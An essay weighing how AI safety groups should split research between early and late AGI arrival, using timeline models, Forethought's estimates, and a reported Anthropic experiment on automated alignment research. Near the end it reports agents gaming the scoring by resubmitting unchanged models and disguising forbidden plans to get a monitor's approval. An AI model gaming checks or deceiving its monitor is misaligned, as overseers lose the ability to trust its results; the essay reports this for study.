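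With a spillover of 5%, the lost time would amount to 12 to 21 researcher-years, and the project would do more harm than good. The harm and benefit would be equal at a spillover of about 2% to 4%, depending on how fast compute grows.

People who discount a project's harm because others would soon have done the work anyway can easily forget to discount its benefit for the same reason. One critic of Christiano argued that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, his work on it was neutral at best. Christiano answered that the main effect of most work in science and engineering is to make something happen sooner. This applies to both the spillover and the safety gain. But the two discounts can differ, because companies have more reason to develop the profitable part of a result. A project looks best when companies would soon have produced its spillover anyway but not its safety gain.

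Christiano expects researchers to underestimate the risks of their own work, partly because they are attached to it and partly because the people least worried about a project are the most likely to do it. A group should therefore ask someone with no stake in the project to estimate its spillover and the chance that others would have done the work anyway.

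## How to weigh early arrival against late arrival

How much of its work a safety group should aim at early AGI depends on both how likely early arrival is and leverage, which is how much good a unit of effort does if AGI arrives at a given time. Suppose a group gives AGI a 30% chance of arriving by the end of 2030, and an hour of work does three times as much good if AGI arrives by then as it does if AGI arrives later. Early arrival then deserves more than 30% of the group's work.

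*Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) presents two small models for comparing early and late arrival of AI. In these models, AI comes "soon" if it arrives within 20 years (by 2035) and "later" if it takes 20 to 70 years. Cotton-Barratt left out dates beyond 70 years because today's safety work would matter less if AI arrived then.

### Why extra work loses value

Both models assume that every doubling of the work on a problem adds the same amount to the chance of solving it. The Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* derives this rule from uncertainty about how much work a problem needs. Suppose a problem takes D researcher-years to solve and anything less achieves nothing. Suppose also that nobody knows D even to the nearest power of ten, meaning roughly that no tenfold range, such as 1,000 to 10,000 researcher-years, seems more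 than 30% likely to contain it.

A simple way to represent this is to pick a lowest plausible difficulty x and a highest y, and give every tenfold range between them the same probability. The chance that z researcher-years will be enough is then

ln(z / x) / ln(y / x)

and one more researcher-year raises that chance by

1 / (z × ln(y / x))

If x is 100 and y is 1,000,000, each doubling of the work adds 7.5 percentage points. After 1,000 researcher-years, one more adds about 0.011 points, and after 10,000 it adds a tenth of that. So the value of a little extra work is inversely proportional to the total work on the problem. In a follow-up, Cotton-Barratt extended the argument from single problems to whole research fields.

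The arrival date matters because the total includes all the work other people will do before the solution is needed. If AGI comes in 2029, few people will have had time to work on safety, so each person's contribution will make more of a difference.

The rule fails when people know more about the problem. If part of a solution will certainly take 1,000 researcher-years, the first few hundred can't solve the problem. If a slow but reliable method is known to take 100,000 researcher-years, the chance of success jumps near that figure.

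### Two models with opposite answers

Cotton-Barratt's direct-work model assumes that a group's work has no effect on how much work others do later:

v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × n(S)/n(L) × r(L)/r(S)

S stands for AI arriving soon and L for AI arriving later. For each case, v is the value of a little extra work aimed at it, and p is its probability. The variable n is how relevant today's work will turn out to be, given that researchers can't see clearly what future AI will look like. The variable r is the total work the problem will receive in time. Its ratio is inverted because extra work is worth less when the total is larger.

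His growth model assumes that work attracts more work, for example because researchers train students and win over funders. If the total grows exponentially in this way, a group that adds 1% to it today keeps it 1% higher from then on. Under the doubling rule, that 1% is worth the same whenever AGI arrives. What matters is how easily a group can add 1%, which depends on h, the work already done:

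v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × h(L)/h(S)

Researchers at the institute supplied the estimates.

| Input | Estimates | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Probability, p(S)/p(L) | eight, from 0.17 to 1.7 | 0.22 |
| Relevance of today's work, n(S)/n(L) | 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3 | 1.5 |
| Total work in time, r(L)/r(S) | 1.4, 5, 10, 20, 30 | 10 |
| Work already done, h(L)/h(S) | 1, 1.5, 3, 6.5, 10 | 3 |

With the medians, the direct-work model gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3, so extra work aimed at early arrival is about three times as valuable as extra work aimed at late arrival. The growth model gives 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, so work aimed at late arrival is about one and a half times as valuable.

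These are a handful of guesses from one institute, and the eight probability estimates were made after a group discussion, so they aren't independent. The direct-work model gives results from 0.12, using all the lowest estimates, to 153, using all the highest. Probably nobody held all the extreme views at once, but Cotton-Barratt noted that switching from one person's estimates to another's could reverse the answer.

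He also warned that the result depends heavily on the doubling rule. If the value of extra work instead falls only with the square root of the total, then ten times the total work cuts that value by a factor of 3.2 rather than 10, and the direct-work model gives 1.04, almost a tie.

Cotton-Barratt designed the two models to err in opposite directions and expected the truth to lie between them. He was most confident that work on one case isn't several orders of magnitude more valuable than work on the other, so an unusually good project aimed at one is often better than a typical project aimed at the other. He also tentatively thought the field was neglecting early arrival, partly because people don't like to spend twenty years on something that will probably look like a waste of time afterwards.

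### What a faster pace changes

If faster progress doubles the odds of early arrival and nothing else changes, the direct-work model gives 6.6 and the growth model gives 1.32. The growth model then switches from favouring late arrival to favouring early arrival, as the direct-work model already did. With the other medians unchanged and counting only his two periods, the growth model favours early arrival once its chance passes 25%, and the direct-work model does so once it passes about 6%.

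Extra money alone is unlikely to double the odds of AGI by the end of 2030. In the illustrative figures, doubling the odds would raise the probability from 30% to 46%. The permanent 10% increase in research compute considered earlier raises it only to 30.4%, which increases the odds by 2%. Doubling research compute increases the odds by only 15%. A finding about how well AI can do AI research, such as METR's assessment of Anthropic, could shift a forecast enough to change the growth model's result, but an ordinary funding announcement could not.

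The 2015 inputs are also out of date. A group can re-estimate r(L)/r(S) by assuming that total work on safety grows at a steady rate, so that the ratio is the factor by which that work grows between the two dates. If 2029 and 2036 are the typical early and late dates, growth of 10% a year gives a ratio of 1.9, and 25% gives 4.8. With illustrative probabilities of 30% for 2027–2030 and 40% for 2031–2040, and the old median for relevance, the direct-work model gives between 2.2 and 5.4.

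If a boom brings every date forward by a year, the early and late cases both lose a year of safety work, so r(L)/r(S) stays the same. Each remaining hour of that work becomes more valuable in both cases, and only the change in probabilities is a reason to give early arrival more weight.

A boom may also bring in money for safety. If that money doubled the work done before an early arrival and left the late case unchanged, it would cancel a doubling of the odds, and the direct-work model's result would return from 6.6 to 3.3. But donations only help once someone has turned them into useful work. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) predicts that if AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027, the safety community will be fairly rich from its investments in AI companies but probably unable to spend most of the money effectively in time. If the community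 saves the money and AGI comes late, the extra spending raises r(L) instead, which strengthens the case for early work.

The input h has probably changed most. In 2015, the median estimate was that three times as much past work had aimed at late arrival as at early arrival. Ord (2026), in *Broad Timelines*, thinks the people working on AI risk now hedge strongly against early arrival and may even be betting on it, though he admits that the whole portfolio is hard to see. If past work is now evenly split, the growth model with the illustrative odds gives 0.75, which favours late arrival. If twice as much has aimed at early arrival as at late, it gives 0.38.

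The events that made early AGI more likely may also have made preparing for it less neglected. A group that looks only at the changed forecast will overestimate how much it should shift its research towards early arrival.

### Forethought's case for later dates

William MacAskill and Mia Taylor, who wrote Forethought's note in January 2026, argue that comparisons like these leave something out. A group that prevents AI from taking over does only as much good as the future it saves is worth:

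good done = reduction in takeover risk × value of the future without a takeover

Other groups try to make that future better, for example by preventing someone from using AI to stage a coup. For them,

good done = improvement in the future × chance of avoiding a takeover

The note compares three cases, in which AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. Taylor and MacAskill estimate the value of the future in each case by multiplying the chances of avoiding four failures. They assume that any one of these failures would make a near-best future very unlikely, and that near-best futures account for most of the expected value.

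| Taylor's estimate / MacAskill's estimate | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 people don't end up controlling nearly everything | 76% / 80.1% | 80% / 86.5% | 75% / 80.1% |
| No other catastrophe, such as a pandemic or great-power war | 97% / 98.5% | 96% / 97% | 95% / 95.5% |
| People with good enough values have power | 57% / 16% | 65% / 19.5% | 55% / 13.7% |
| People reflect well and bargain well with others | 50% / 34.5% | 55% / 41.6% | 40% / 40.1% |
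| Value of the future, as printed | 0.21 / 0.044 | 0.27 / 0.068 | 0.14 / 0.043 |

On this scale, 0 is an AI takeover and 1 is the best future humanity could achieve. The 2035 case scores 29% higher than the 2027 case on Taylor's estimates and 54% higher on MacAskill's.

If AI automates research later, they expect it to improve more slowly afterward. One reason is that if each improvement is hard to find, automation arrives later and progress after it is also slower. Institutions then get more warning and more help from AI systems that people still control. Taylor puts the risk of a coup in a dominant United States at 22% in the 2027 case, 10% in the 2035 case and 7% in the 2045 case.

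By 2045, the danger of China gaining a decisive strategic advantage (a lead big enough to dominate the world) outweighs this benefit. Taylor puts the chance of this at 50%, compared with 10% in the 2027 case. Both authors think extreme concentration of power would be about 50% likely if China led.

The estimates imply that, leaving aside how likely each case is, a group should focus on the 2027 case only if it can reduce takeover risk there by at least 30–50% more than in the 2035 case. At the top of that range, a group that could cut the risk by one percentage point in the 2035 case would need to cut it by more than about 1.5 points in the 2027 case.

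This adjustment is small compared with the disagreements over neglect. It would reduce the direct-work model's original result from 3.3 to between 2.2 and 2.5, which still favours early arrival. With the odds doubled, the growth model's result would fall from 1.32 to between 0.9 and 1.0. The dates in Forethought's note differ from Cotton-Barratt's, so these figures show only the rough size of the effect.

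The 30–50% advantage is also fragile, because most of it comes from the rows on values and reflection, where Taylor calls her own numbers "illegible guesses". The first two rows of the table make the 2035 future only 4–6% better than the 2027 one. The 2045 column also seems to contain an arithmetic error. Taylor's four percentages multiply to 0.16, not 0.14, so her 2035 future is about 75% better than her 2045 one instead of 93%.

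Taylor and MacAskill say they could easily have ranked the 2027 future highest if they had used a slightly different model or made their estimates on another day. They think the idea of counting the future's value matters more than their numbers, and that seems right.

#### More resources and better understanding

Forethought also argues that later arrival gives safety groups more time to grow. It cites growth of 10–25% a year in the effective altruism community, which supplies many of the people and much of the money in AI safety. According to a footnote in the forum version, *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage*, the number of people grew by an estimated 10–20% a year from 2015 to 2020, and committed money grew by about 24% a year after subtracting funds from the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX. At 10–25% a year, resources would grow two- to sixfold over the eight years from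 2027 to 2035.

Under the doubling rule, a larger budget gives a group more influence only if the group outgrows everyone else. Suppose it does 1% of all safety work today and grows by 20% a year, while the rest of the field grows by 30%. After eight years, it has more than four times its current resources but does about 0.5% of the work. Forethought itself expects governments and other funders to spend more on takeover risk if AGI comes later, which would leave fewer good opportunities.

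A stronger argument for later arrival is that it gives researchers time to understand the dangers better, which can make each hour of work more useful. Forethought points out that researchers have analysed some important dangers in depth only in the last few years, such as gradual disempowerment, in which people slowly lose control to AI without any sudden takeover. Another ten years of research might reveal much better ways to help.

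#### Different answers for different groups

Forethought thinks researchers and policymakers who know the field well and can start immediately plausibly meet the threshold for focusing on early arrival. If AGI comes soon, skilled people will be scarce and there will be little time to train more. It thinks funders should focus on arrival closer to 2035, because they would struggle to spend tens of billions of dollars well in a year or two. If progress is slower, they may also have longer to pay for controlled AI systems that can do safety research.

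The note tentatively recommends focusing on long timelines, such as AGI arriving in 2045, for work on improving the future after a takeover has been avoided. Its reasoning is that takeover is probably less likely if AGI comes late, so this work is more likely to matter. For example, if the chance of avoiding takeover were 60% in an early case and 80% in a late one, the same improvement would be worth a third more in the late case.

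But people may be able to improve the future more in one case than in the other. Many safety researchers now work at or with leading AI companies, and they would probably lose influence if governments took over AI projects or Chinese companies moved ahead. Taylor and MacAskill are unsure whether people could improve the future more if AGI arrives early or late.

### Replies in favour of early dates

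In *What timelines to act on*, Delaney lists considerations on both sides and leans slightly towards early dates. He suggests the safety field should perhaps focus on the 30th percentile of its timelines. In the illustrative figures, that is the end of 2030, five years before the median.

One argument for giving early arrival more weight is that it is easier to predict. If AGI arrives in 2028, it will probably come from a company that already leads the field, using methods that researchers can study now. If it arrives in 2035, much of that may have changed. Ord, whose *Broad Timelines* argues for taking long timelines seriously, points out that there were no large language models nine years before he wrote. He also expects possible changes of government, a stronger Chinese chip industry and a very different public mood about AI by 2035.

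In a reply to Ord, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt agrees that people can target their work better if less has changed. He adds that they think more practically about a danger that feels close. In Cotton-Barratt's direct-work model, the relevance ratio represents predictability. The five estimates of that ratio ranged from 0.5 to 3, so even his colleagues didn't all expect predictability to favour early arrival.

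#### Higher risk in the early case

Greenblatt also thinks that early arrival is riskier and that most safety measures do more good where the risk is higher. Forethought agrees about the risk. If AI improves very fast, people have less time to use weaker, trusted systems to check stronger ones. The best counterargument Forethought gives is that today's models learn from human writing, which may make them easier to train to act on human values than systems built some other way would be.

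Delaney calls a related argument firefighting. If disaster is unlikely overall, most of the danger probably lies in the cases where AGI comes unusually soon. Suppose the chance of disaster is 20% if AGI arrives by the end of 2030, 5% if it arrives from 2031 to 2039, and 2% if it arrives later. In the illustrative timeline, AGI has a 30% chance of arriving in the earliest period, but that period carries 70% of the risk. Half the risk falls before about the 21st percentile of the timeline, close to the 20th percentile Delaney gives as an example.

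This shows where disasters are most likely, which may not be where people can prevent them. Work on a danger that nobody could reduce in time would not help.

#### The option to switch later

A group that prepares for early arrival can usually change its plans if AGI turns out to be further away, but a group that prepares for late arrival may have no time left to adjust if AGI comes early. Greenblatt expects work aimed at short timelines to transfer fairly well to long ones, and thinks the reverse works less well in practice. Forethought partly agrees, since researchers who work on urgent problems now can move to other problems later.

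The value of this option depends on what the group postpones. Suppose a project takes five years and is useful only if it finishes before AGI. Under the illustrative figures, it has a 66% chance of finishing in time if the group starts it at the beginning of 2027, and a 58% chance if the group first spends two years on urgent work. The delay reduces the project's expected value by about 12%, a loss that could be worth accepting for two years of work on early arrival.

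Starting late does much more harm when the work compounds. A research community that grows by 25% a year will be 36% smaller at any given date if it starts two years later. Delaney makes the same exception for community building, which nobody can rush at the end.

Focusing on early arrival can also harm later work. Cotton-Barratt worried that if too many people seemed confident AI was coming soon and it didn't arrive, they would look silly and find it harder to get attention for late arrival. Ord shares this concern. A group can reduce this risk by publishing its whole forecast instead of a single year.

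#### An attempt to put numbers on leverage

tlevin (2026), in *Timelines to what?*, starts with the share of important decisions about AI that people will make in each period, not with a capability milestone. The shares come from a conversation with Greenblatt. He gives full automation of AI research about a 25% chance by September 2028 but places only 15% of the important decisions before 2029.

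tlevin then multiplies each share by a guess at how much leverage people have in that period and rescales the results to 100%.

| Period | Share of important decisions | Leverage | Share after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13% |

The leverage figures alone move the period before 2029 from least important to most important. *Timelines to what?* concedes that these figures may be completely wrong, since they come from a 2024 internal survey that asked a slightly different question. If people have only 1.5 times the leverage before 2029 and two thirds of it after 2036, the share before 2029 falls from 44% to 24%. The method is still useful because it requires a group to state its assumption about leverage separately from its forecast.

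### If disaster is very likely

Some people who are very worried about AI draw the opposite conclusion and plan for long timelines. Delaney calls this "playing to your outs", after the cards that could still save a losing hand in poker. The argument is that if early AGI almost certainly means disaster, a group can do little to prevent it and should assume that AGI will come late, when the group's work could make a difference.

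The argument relies on a different picture of success from Cotton-Barratt's. Suppose the chance of success follows an S-shaped logistic curve as people make more progress on safety. At the bottom of the curve, the problem is so far from solved that a little more progress hardly helps. At the top, people would probably have succeeded anyway. If P is the chance of success, the value of a small push is proportional to

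P × (1 − P)

This is highest when P is 50%. The table uses invented chances of success to compare the same push in an early case and a late case.

| View | Success if AGI is early | Success if AGI is late | Where a push does more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 70% | 95% | Early, by 4.4 times |
| In between | 35% | 65% | Equal |
| Pessimist | 5% | 30% | Late, by 4.4 times |

All three people think late arrival is safer, but the optimist and the pessimist should focus on opposite cases. The firefighting argument is also much weaker for the pessimist. If disaster is 95% likely in the early period, 85% in the middle and 70% in the late one, the median disaster occurs at the 46th percentile of the illustrative timeline, only slightly before the median arrival of AGI.

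The pessimist's conclusion depends on confidence that early AGI would go badly. If the pessimist admits a one-in-five chance that the optimist is right, the advantage of aiming at late arrival falls from a factor of 4.4 to 2.2. At the illustrative odds, the overall preference for late arrival falls from a factor of about 5.9 to 3.0. Differences in neglect or predictability could cancel the remaining preference.

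A pessimist could also try to delay AGI. One commenter on *Broad Timelines* argues that short timelines make alignment research look less promising, and that the field should do more to lengthen them. In the pessimist's row, moving one percentage point of probability from early to late arrival raises the overall chance of success by a quarter of a point, though it is unclear whether a safety group could cause that shift.

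### Which disagreements are about facts

Most of the disagreement is about facts, but people have to decide before they can check some of them, such as how quickly AI will improve after it automates research or whether China will lead in 2045. The chance that early AGI goes badly is also a factual question, and the answer can determine whether a group should aim for early or late arrival.

The choice between preventing takeover and improving the future depends more on values. MacAskill's standard for good enough values is stricter than Taylor's, partly because he gives some weight to the idea that only people broadly sympathetic to utilitarianism would meet it. On Forethought's scale, cutting takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2027 case is worth 0.0021 by Taylor's estimates and 0.0004 by MacAskill's. Someone with MacAskill's standard has more reason to work on improving the future,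 and so to focus on late arrival. Someone who thinks all futures without a takeover are about equally good can ignore the 30–50% adjustment.

Greenblatt's reply to Ord separates disagreements about values from disagreements about facts fairly well. The counterargument he takes most seriously is that much of the field should work on better futures, and that this work has more leverage if AGI comes late. The first claim is largely about values, and the second is about facts. He currently rejects both but is very uncertain.

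People with the same beliefs and values may have good reason to make different choices. Delaney thinks employees of frontier companies should focus more on very early dates than high-school students should. In an interview with Wiblin (2026), Ord accepted that work on short timelines is more concrete and more neglected, but he wanted people to specialize in different dates so that together they cover the whole range. He also said that his colleagues focus too much on early arrival, while governments pay far too little attention to it.

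For an experienced team working on takeover risk, the arguments favour giving early arrival more weight than its probability alone would justify. The case is much weaker for funders, for people who are still training and for groups that mainly want to improve what comes after AGI. The most useful thing for all of them to learn is how much safety work already aims at each period. tlevin suspects that the field's current allocation is close to his weighted shares, while Ord fears that it gives too much weight to early dates. Researchers could find out by asking safety groups when each project needs to produce useful results. With the illustrative odds, the growth model favours early arrival only if at least a third more past work has aimed at late arrival than at early.

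## How to choose research topics by when they pay off

Two safety groups can agree on how likely early AGI is and still disagree about what to study. If AGI arrives in 2028, a test for dangerous abilities that takes three months to build could be useful several times before then, but a mathematical theory that needs ten years of work will be unfinished. If AGI arrives in 2040, the theory could matter a great deal, and the test will be long out of date.

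### Four questions about a topic

A group should first estimate a topic's lead time, which runs from the start of the research until people who build or govern AI can use the results. This includes adoption, so a training method that takes two years to develop and another year to reach a company's models has a lead time of three years. A group that expects companies to hand their research to AI before AGI arrives should count back from that handover rather than from AGI.

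It also matters whether the steps have to follow one another, because more staff can only speed up work that people can do side by side:

time needed = T × (s + (1 − s) / n)

T is the time the project would take with its present staff, s is the share of the work that must be done in sequence, and n is the factor by which the staff grows. With four times the staff, a six-year project takes about two years if a tenth of the work is sequential, but almost four years if half of it is.

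The right people may also be hard to find. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit known for work on the theory of alignment, had this problem. Its *2018 Update* (2018) reports that the only way it had previously known to speed up its research was to hire an unusual kind of mathematician.

Research that depends on today's kind of AI model will probably be less useful if AGI comes late. The 2014 *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* tried to avoid this dependence by choosing theoretical problems that almost any advanced AI would raise, whether it came in ten years or a hundred.

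Finally, AI systems could probably finish research that people start if someone can easily check the result. A test score is easy to check, but it is much harder to check whether a mathematical definition of a safe goal captures what people care about, even if every proof that uses it is correct.

The table gives rough answers for five kinds of work. They are judgments, and individual projects will differ.

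| Topic | Lead time | Sequential steps | Depends on today's models | Could AI finish it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing current models | Weeks to months | Few | Heavily | Mostly, once people decide what to measure |
| Interpretability | Months for one tool, years for a full account | Some | Partly | The parts with measurable results |
| Theory of alignment | Many years | Many | Little | Proofs more easily than definitions |
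| Automating safety research | Months | Few | Partly | Increasingly, as models improve |
| Training new researchers | Two years or more | Many | Little | No, but AI may do some of their future work |

Testing can affect decisions quickly. For example, forecasters changed their predicted dates within days of METR's assessment of Anthropic. But a test stops being informative once every new model passes it.

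Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, is harder to classify by when it pays off. A complete explanation of a large model may be many years away, but partial results are already useful. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* describes AI agents that adjusted a model's internal activity while it wrote, so that it flattered users less, and then trained the model on its own improved answers. Researchers can reuse techniques like this on new models with a similar design, but they have to adapt them to each one.

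Training people is slow because newcomers need experience before they can do much. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) recruited 28 experienced safety researchers to compare with AI. These researchers had worked in the field for 2.5 years on average. Someone who starts in January 2027 would have that much experience in mid-2029.

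### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers for four of the topics. "Early" means AGI by the end of 2028, "middle" means 2029–2032, and "late" means 2033 or later. Each value is how much good one more researcher-year would do if AGI arrives in that period, after allowing for replaceability and capability spillover.

| Topic | Early | Middle | Late | Score at 25%, 40%, 35% | Score at 35%, 40%, 25% |
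|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing current models | 10 | 5 | 1 | 4.85 | 5.75 |
| Theory of alignment | 1 | 6 | 12 | 6.85 | 5.75 |
| Automating safety research | 6 | 8 | 5 | 6.45 | 6.55 |
| Training new researchers | 0 | 8 | 10 | 6.70 | 5.70 |

Each score is the sum of a topic's values in the three periods, each multiplied by the probability of that period. For theory, the first score is 0.25 × 1 + 0.40 × 6 + 0.35 × 12 = 6.85. Automation is worth most in the middle period because AI will be able to do more of the research by then than in the early period, and by the late period other people will probably have built the tools anyway.

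Theory scores highest under the first forecast. The second forecast moves every date one year earlier, and automation then scores highest. Automation's score hardly changes, but theory's falls by more than a point because it depends so much on AGI arriving late.

The ranking is also sensitive to the values, which nobody can estimate to within 5%. Lowering theory's late value from 12 to 11.5 would put training ahead without any change in the forecast. The earlier illustrative table gave the three periods probabilities of 30%, 40% and 30%. Its periods were longer, but using those probabilities with the values above would put automation ahead from the start, at 6.5 against 6.3 for theory.

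### How much money it takes to change the answer

A one-year shift is far larger than most funding news could justify. If compute grows fivefold a year, a permanent 10% rise in research compute brings AGI forward by 22 days under the date-shift rule. If each year near the boundaries between periods has ten percentage points of probability, about 0.6 points then move from late to middle, and another 0.6 from middle to early. Theory's score falls to 6.78 and automation's rises to 6.46, but the ranking stays the same.

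For each point that crosses both boundaries, theory loses 0.11 and automation gains 0.01. Theory starts 0.40 ahead, so automation catches up after about 3.3 points, which corresponds to a shift of four months. The table shows the permanent rise in research compute needed to cause that shift.

| Growth of research compute per year | Rise needed to change the leading topic |
|---|---|
| 5 times | 71% |
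| 2.5 times | 36% |
| 1.4 times | 12% |

The largest data-centre operators have raised their 2026 spending plans by 14% since January. Even if all of that increase became research compute, it would move only 0.8 to 1.4 points across each boundary at the two faster growth rates.

The shift needed to put automation ahead also depends on how the forecast spreads its probability over time. The earlier illustrative table had only four percentage points of probability in the year after its first boundary and two in the year after its second. If the probability were spread that thinly here, the forecast would have to shift by sixteen months to put automation ahead.

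If extra investment takes years to turn into data centres, it might bring forward only the late AGI dates. In that case, training new researchers becomes the best option once 3.75 points of probability have moved from the late period to the middle one, and automation becomes the best option after five points. Training comes to rank above theory because trainees are almost as valuable in the middle period as in the late one, whereas theory is only half as valuable.

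### Why a mix is better than a single winner

A difference of 0.1 is a poor reason to switch everyone from theory to automation. As more people work on a topic, they use up its best opportunities, and another topic soon becomes the better choice for the next person.

Suppose the doubling rule from the previous section holds, and the scores above apply when all four topics have equal staff. If v is a topic's score and w is the work it gets, the value of a little more work on that topic is proportional to v / w. A field gets the most from its staff when v / w is equal for every topic, so each topic's share of the work should be proportional to its score.

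| Topic | Best share at first | Best share after a one-year shift |
|---|---|---|
| Testing current models | 19.5% | 24.2% |
| Theory of alignment | 27.6% | 24.2% |
| Automating safety research | 26.0% | 27.6% |
| Training new researchers | 27.0% | 24.0% |

A full year's shift in timelines moves about one researcher in sixteen. The 10% rise in compute would move about three in a thousand into testing. The reason to mix topics is diminishing returns. Uncertainty about the values would not be enough by itself, since a field could still put everyone on the topic with the highest expected score.

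These shares are for the whole field, so a team of five doesn't have to split itself across all four topics. It should look for the topic that is furthest below its best share. If four times as many people work on testing as on theory, an extra researcher-year spent on theory is worth 5.6 times as much as one spent on testing. If AGI timelines shift by one year, it is still worth four times as much. Knowing what other groups are working on would therefore help this team more than a better estimate of how investment affects timelines.

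The first few hires on a very small team can be worth more than the doubling rule implies. Two people studying theory, for example, may achieve little until a third joins with a skill they lack. A small group usually does better to build one competent team than to put one person on each topic.

### What Anthropic's automated researchers did

Automation scored well in the example, but that score was based on guesses. An experiment by Chen and colleagues, which Anthropic published in August 2026, is some of the best evidence on what automation can do now. They had AI agents search for training methods that would fix ten known problems in AI models, including deception, flattery of users and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training).

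For each problem, four agents first surveyed the published research. Five others, all running Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a method and wrote it up as a short paper before seeing any results. After a monitoring system approved the code, the agent trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program scored the trained model, and all five agents could read the results before trying again.

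The score measured what share of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result the method had closed. It combined three to five benchmarks with a geometric mean, so a method scored zero if it left any one of them unimproved. The rules barred agents from copying a stronger model's behaviour or training on benchmark questions. The program disqualified any method that significantly worsened the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

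According to Anthropic, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the problem. For all ten problems, the top method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The chosen methods kept working on models up to 4.7 times as large, and models trained with them did better than the untrained model in almost all of the automated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. Improvements from optimizing for a single benchmark didn't carry over in this way.

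For seven of the ten problems, the human researchers had up to eight hours each to propose a method. The best AI method beat the best human one on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. On deception, AI closed 85% of the gap, while the human proposals closed 20% on average. These figures overstate the difference, because Anthropic also reports that the best AI method did only 20% better than the best human one. Chen and colleagues don't treat the result as a direct comparison, because the humans submitted one idea each and could not revise it, while the AI result was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

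The agents were still much cheaper than human researchers. Running five of them for 48 hours cost under $1,000, or about $4 an hour each, not counting the chips used for training. One human researcher cost $1,200 for eight hours.

Chen and colleagues then tried something closer to what companies would need, using an AI model to improve a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that hadn't been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours, it closed 65% of the gap with about 2,400 training examples, while the released model closed 72%. But the same kind of automated conversation was used both to guide the search and to measure the result. The experiment also covered only the ten problems, while Anthropic's full training has to deal with many others.

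#### Where automation may fail

The agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most often, they resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a higher score by chance. In other attempts, they imitated a benchmark's format or disguised a forbidden plan so that the monitor would approve it. None of the methods the researchers reported came from these attempts. The agents usually described the cheating in their written reasoning, which made it easier to catch. Anthropic warns that future models may not describe it.

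A more basic limit is that the agents needed a score to optimize. Researchers can't write a benchmark for a problem they haven't noticed, and some failures may be too rare to show up in a short test. Chen and colleagues also didn't check whether the improvements persist after extensive further training on other tasks.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that many important alignment tasks are hard to supervise, so AI could produce convincing research with errors that neither people nor other AI systems notice. A company might then be confident that its next model was safe when it wasn't, even if the AI doing the research wasn't trying to deceive anyone.

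The worked example therefore understates how much testing and automation support each other. Someone has to find new failures and build varied benchmarks before AI can search for fixes, and the benchmarks need replacing as models get stronger. If this made testing worth 10 in the middle period instead of 5, its first score would rise from 4.85 to 6.85, equal to theory's.

### Could AI finish slow research?

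Research that people can't finish in time may still be worth starting. Vladimir_Nesov (2025), in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, argues that AI systems could take over incomplete research agendas once they can do research. People would then have a say in what those systems work on and rely less on AI's own judgment about what is worth studying. Nesov thinks this applies especially to theory, since interpretability and methods for controlling AI are more likely to be useful soon anyway.

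The argument doesn't require long timelines, and it only has to be partly right for theory to match automation in the worked example after the one-year shift. Unfinished theory would need to be worth 3.3 in the early period instead of 1. Charbel-Raphaël, a critic in the comments, guesses that short timelines make slow research about ten times less useful, which would give theory an early value of 1.2, close to the 1 in the table. He also warns that a flawed agenda could mislead AI researchers, and that people who enjoy theory have a motive to believe in the handover.

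#### Who would have the computing power

Another commenter, Nikola Jurkovic, points out that somebody has to choose to use AI labour on the unfinished agenda. If AI companies control that labour, researchers should work on making their ideas credible to the companies' leaders. He also suggests leaving projects that need a lot of engineering until AI has made engineering easy.

The researcher johnswentworth disagrees about the companies' importance. He expects at least one of them to keep selling access to a model near the frontier, which outsiders could direct as they liked. Lucas Teixeira replies that companies will keep more computing power for themselves once AI can do their research. Outsiders might still have good models, but their work would be too slow to matter. Thane Ruthenis adds that companies may stop offering their strongest models to the public, for example because of the risk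 of cyberattacks. If progress accelerates, even a model 90 days behind the frontier could be far weaker.

The Anthropic experiment gives each side some support. The main tests used a Claude model available to customers, small open models and one chip at a time, and Anthropic has released the code, so an outside group could do similar work today. But only Anthropic could have let an AI work on an early version of Opus 4.8.

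#### Whether capabilities speed up first

Faster safety research may not help if AI speeds up capability research sooner. Suppose AI makes capability research ten times as fast in January but does the same for safety research only in July. In those six months, capability research would make as much progress as it previously would have in five years, while safety research would make only six months' worth. Chen and colleagues think such a lag is plausible, because it is easier to get feedback on whether a model has become more capable than on whether it behaves well over days of independent work.

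The case for starting slow research now is therefore strongest if there is a period when AI can do good theoretical work and people can still check it and act on it. That period might be very short, but another commenter, Davidmanheim, argues that it could be long, since AI far beyond human ability may arrive many years after an early form of AGI.

#### Whether AI needs the head start

Chen and colleagues also tested whether AI does better when it starts from a human idea. They gave the AI one human proposal in each of 30 runs and let it choose its own direction in 30 others. The AI did about equally well in both sets.

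This is weaker evidence against Nesov than it first appears, because both sets of agents had read the same published human research. In a separate test on flattery, removing the survey of that research lowered the share of the gap closed from 29.4% to 20.7%, though this was a single comparison. The agents also followed the literature closely, and 98% of their proposals on flattery used the same published approach. Well-developed published work may therefore influence AI agents' research much more than a rough idea suggested at the last minute. For a theory group, this favours writing up partial results in enough detail that someone else could continue them.

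### How MIRI changed its research as its timelines shortened

MIRI has described its changes of direction in public for over a decade, including one that it attributed partly to growing investment in AI.

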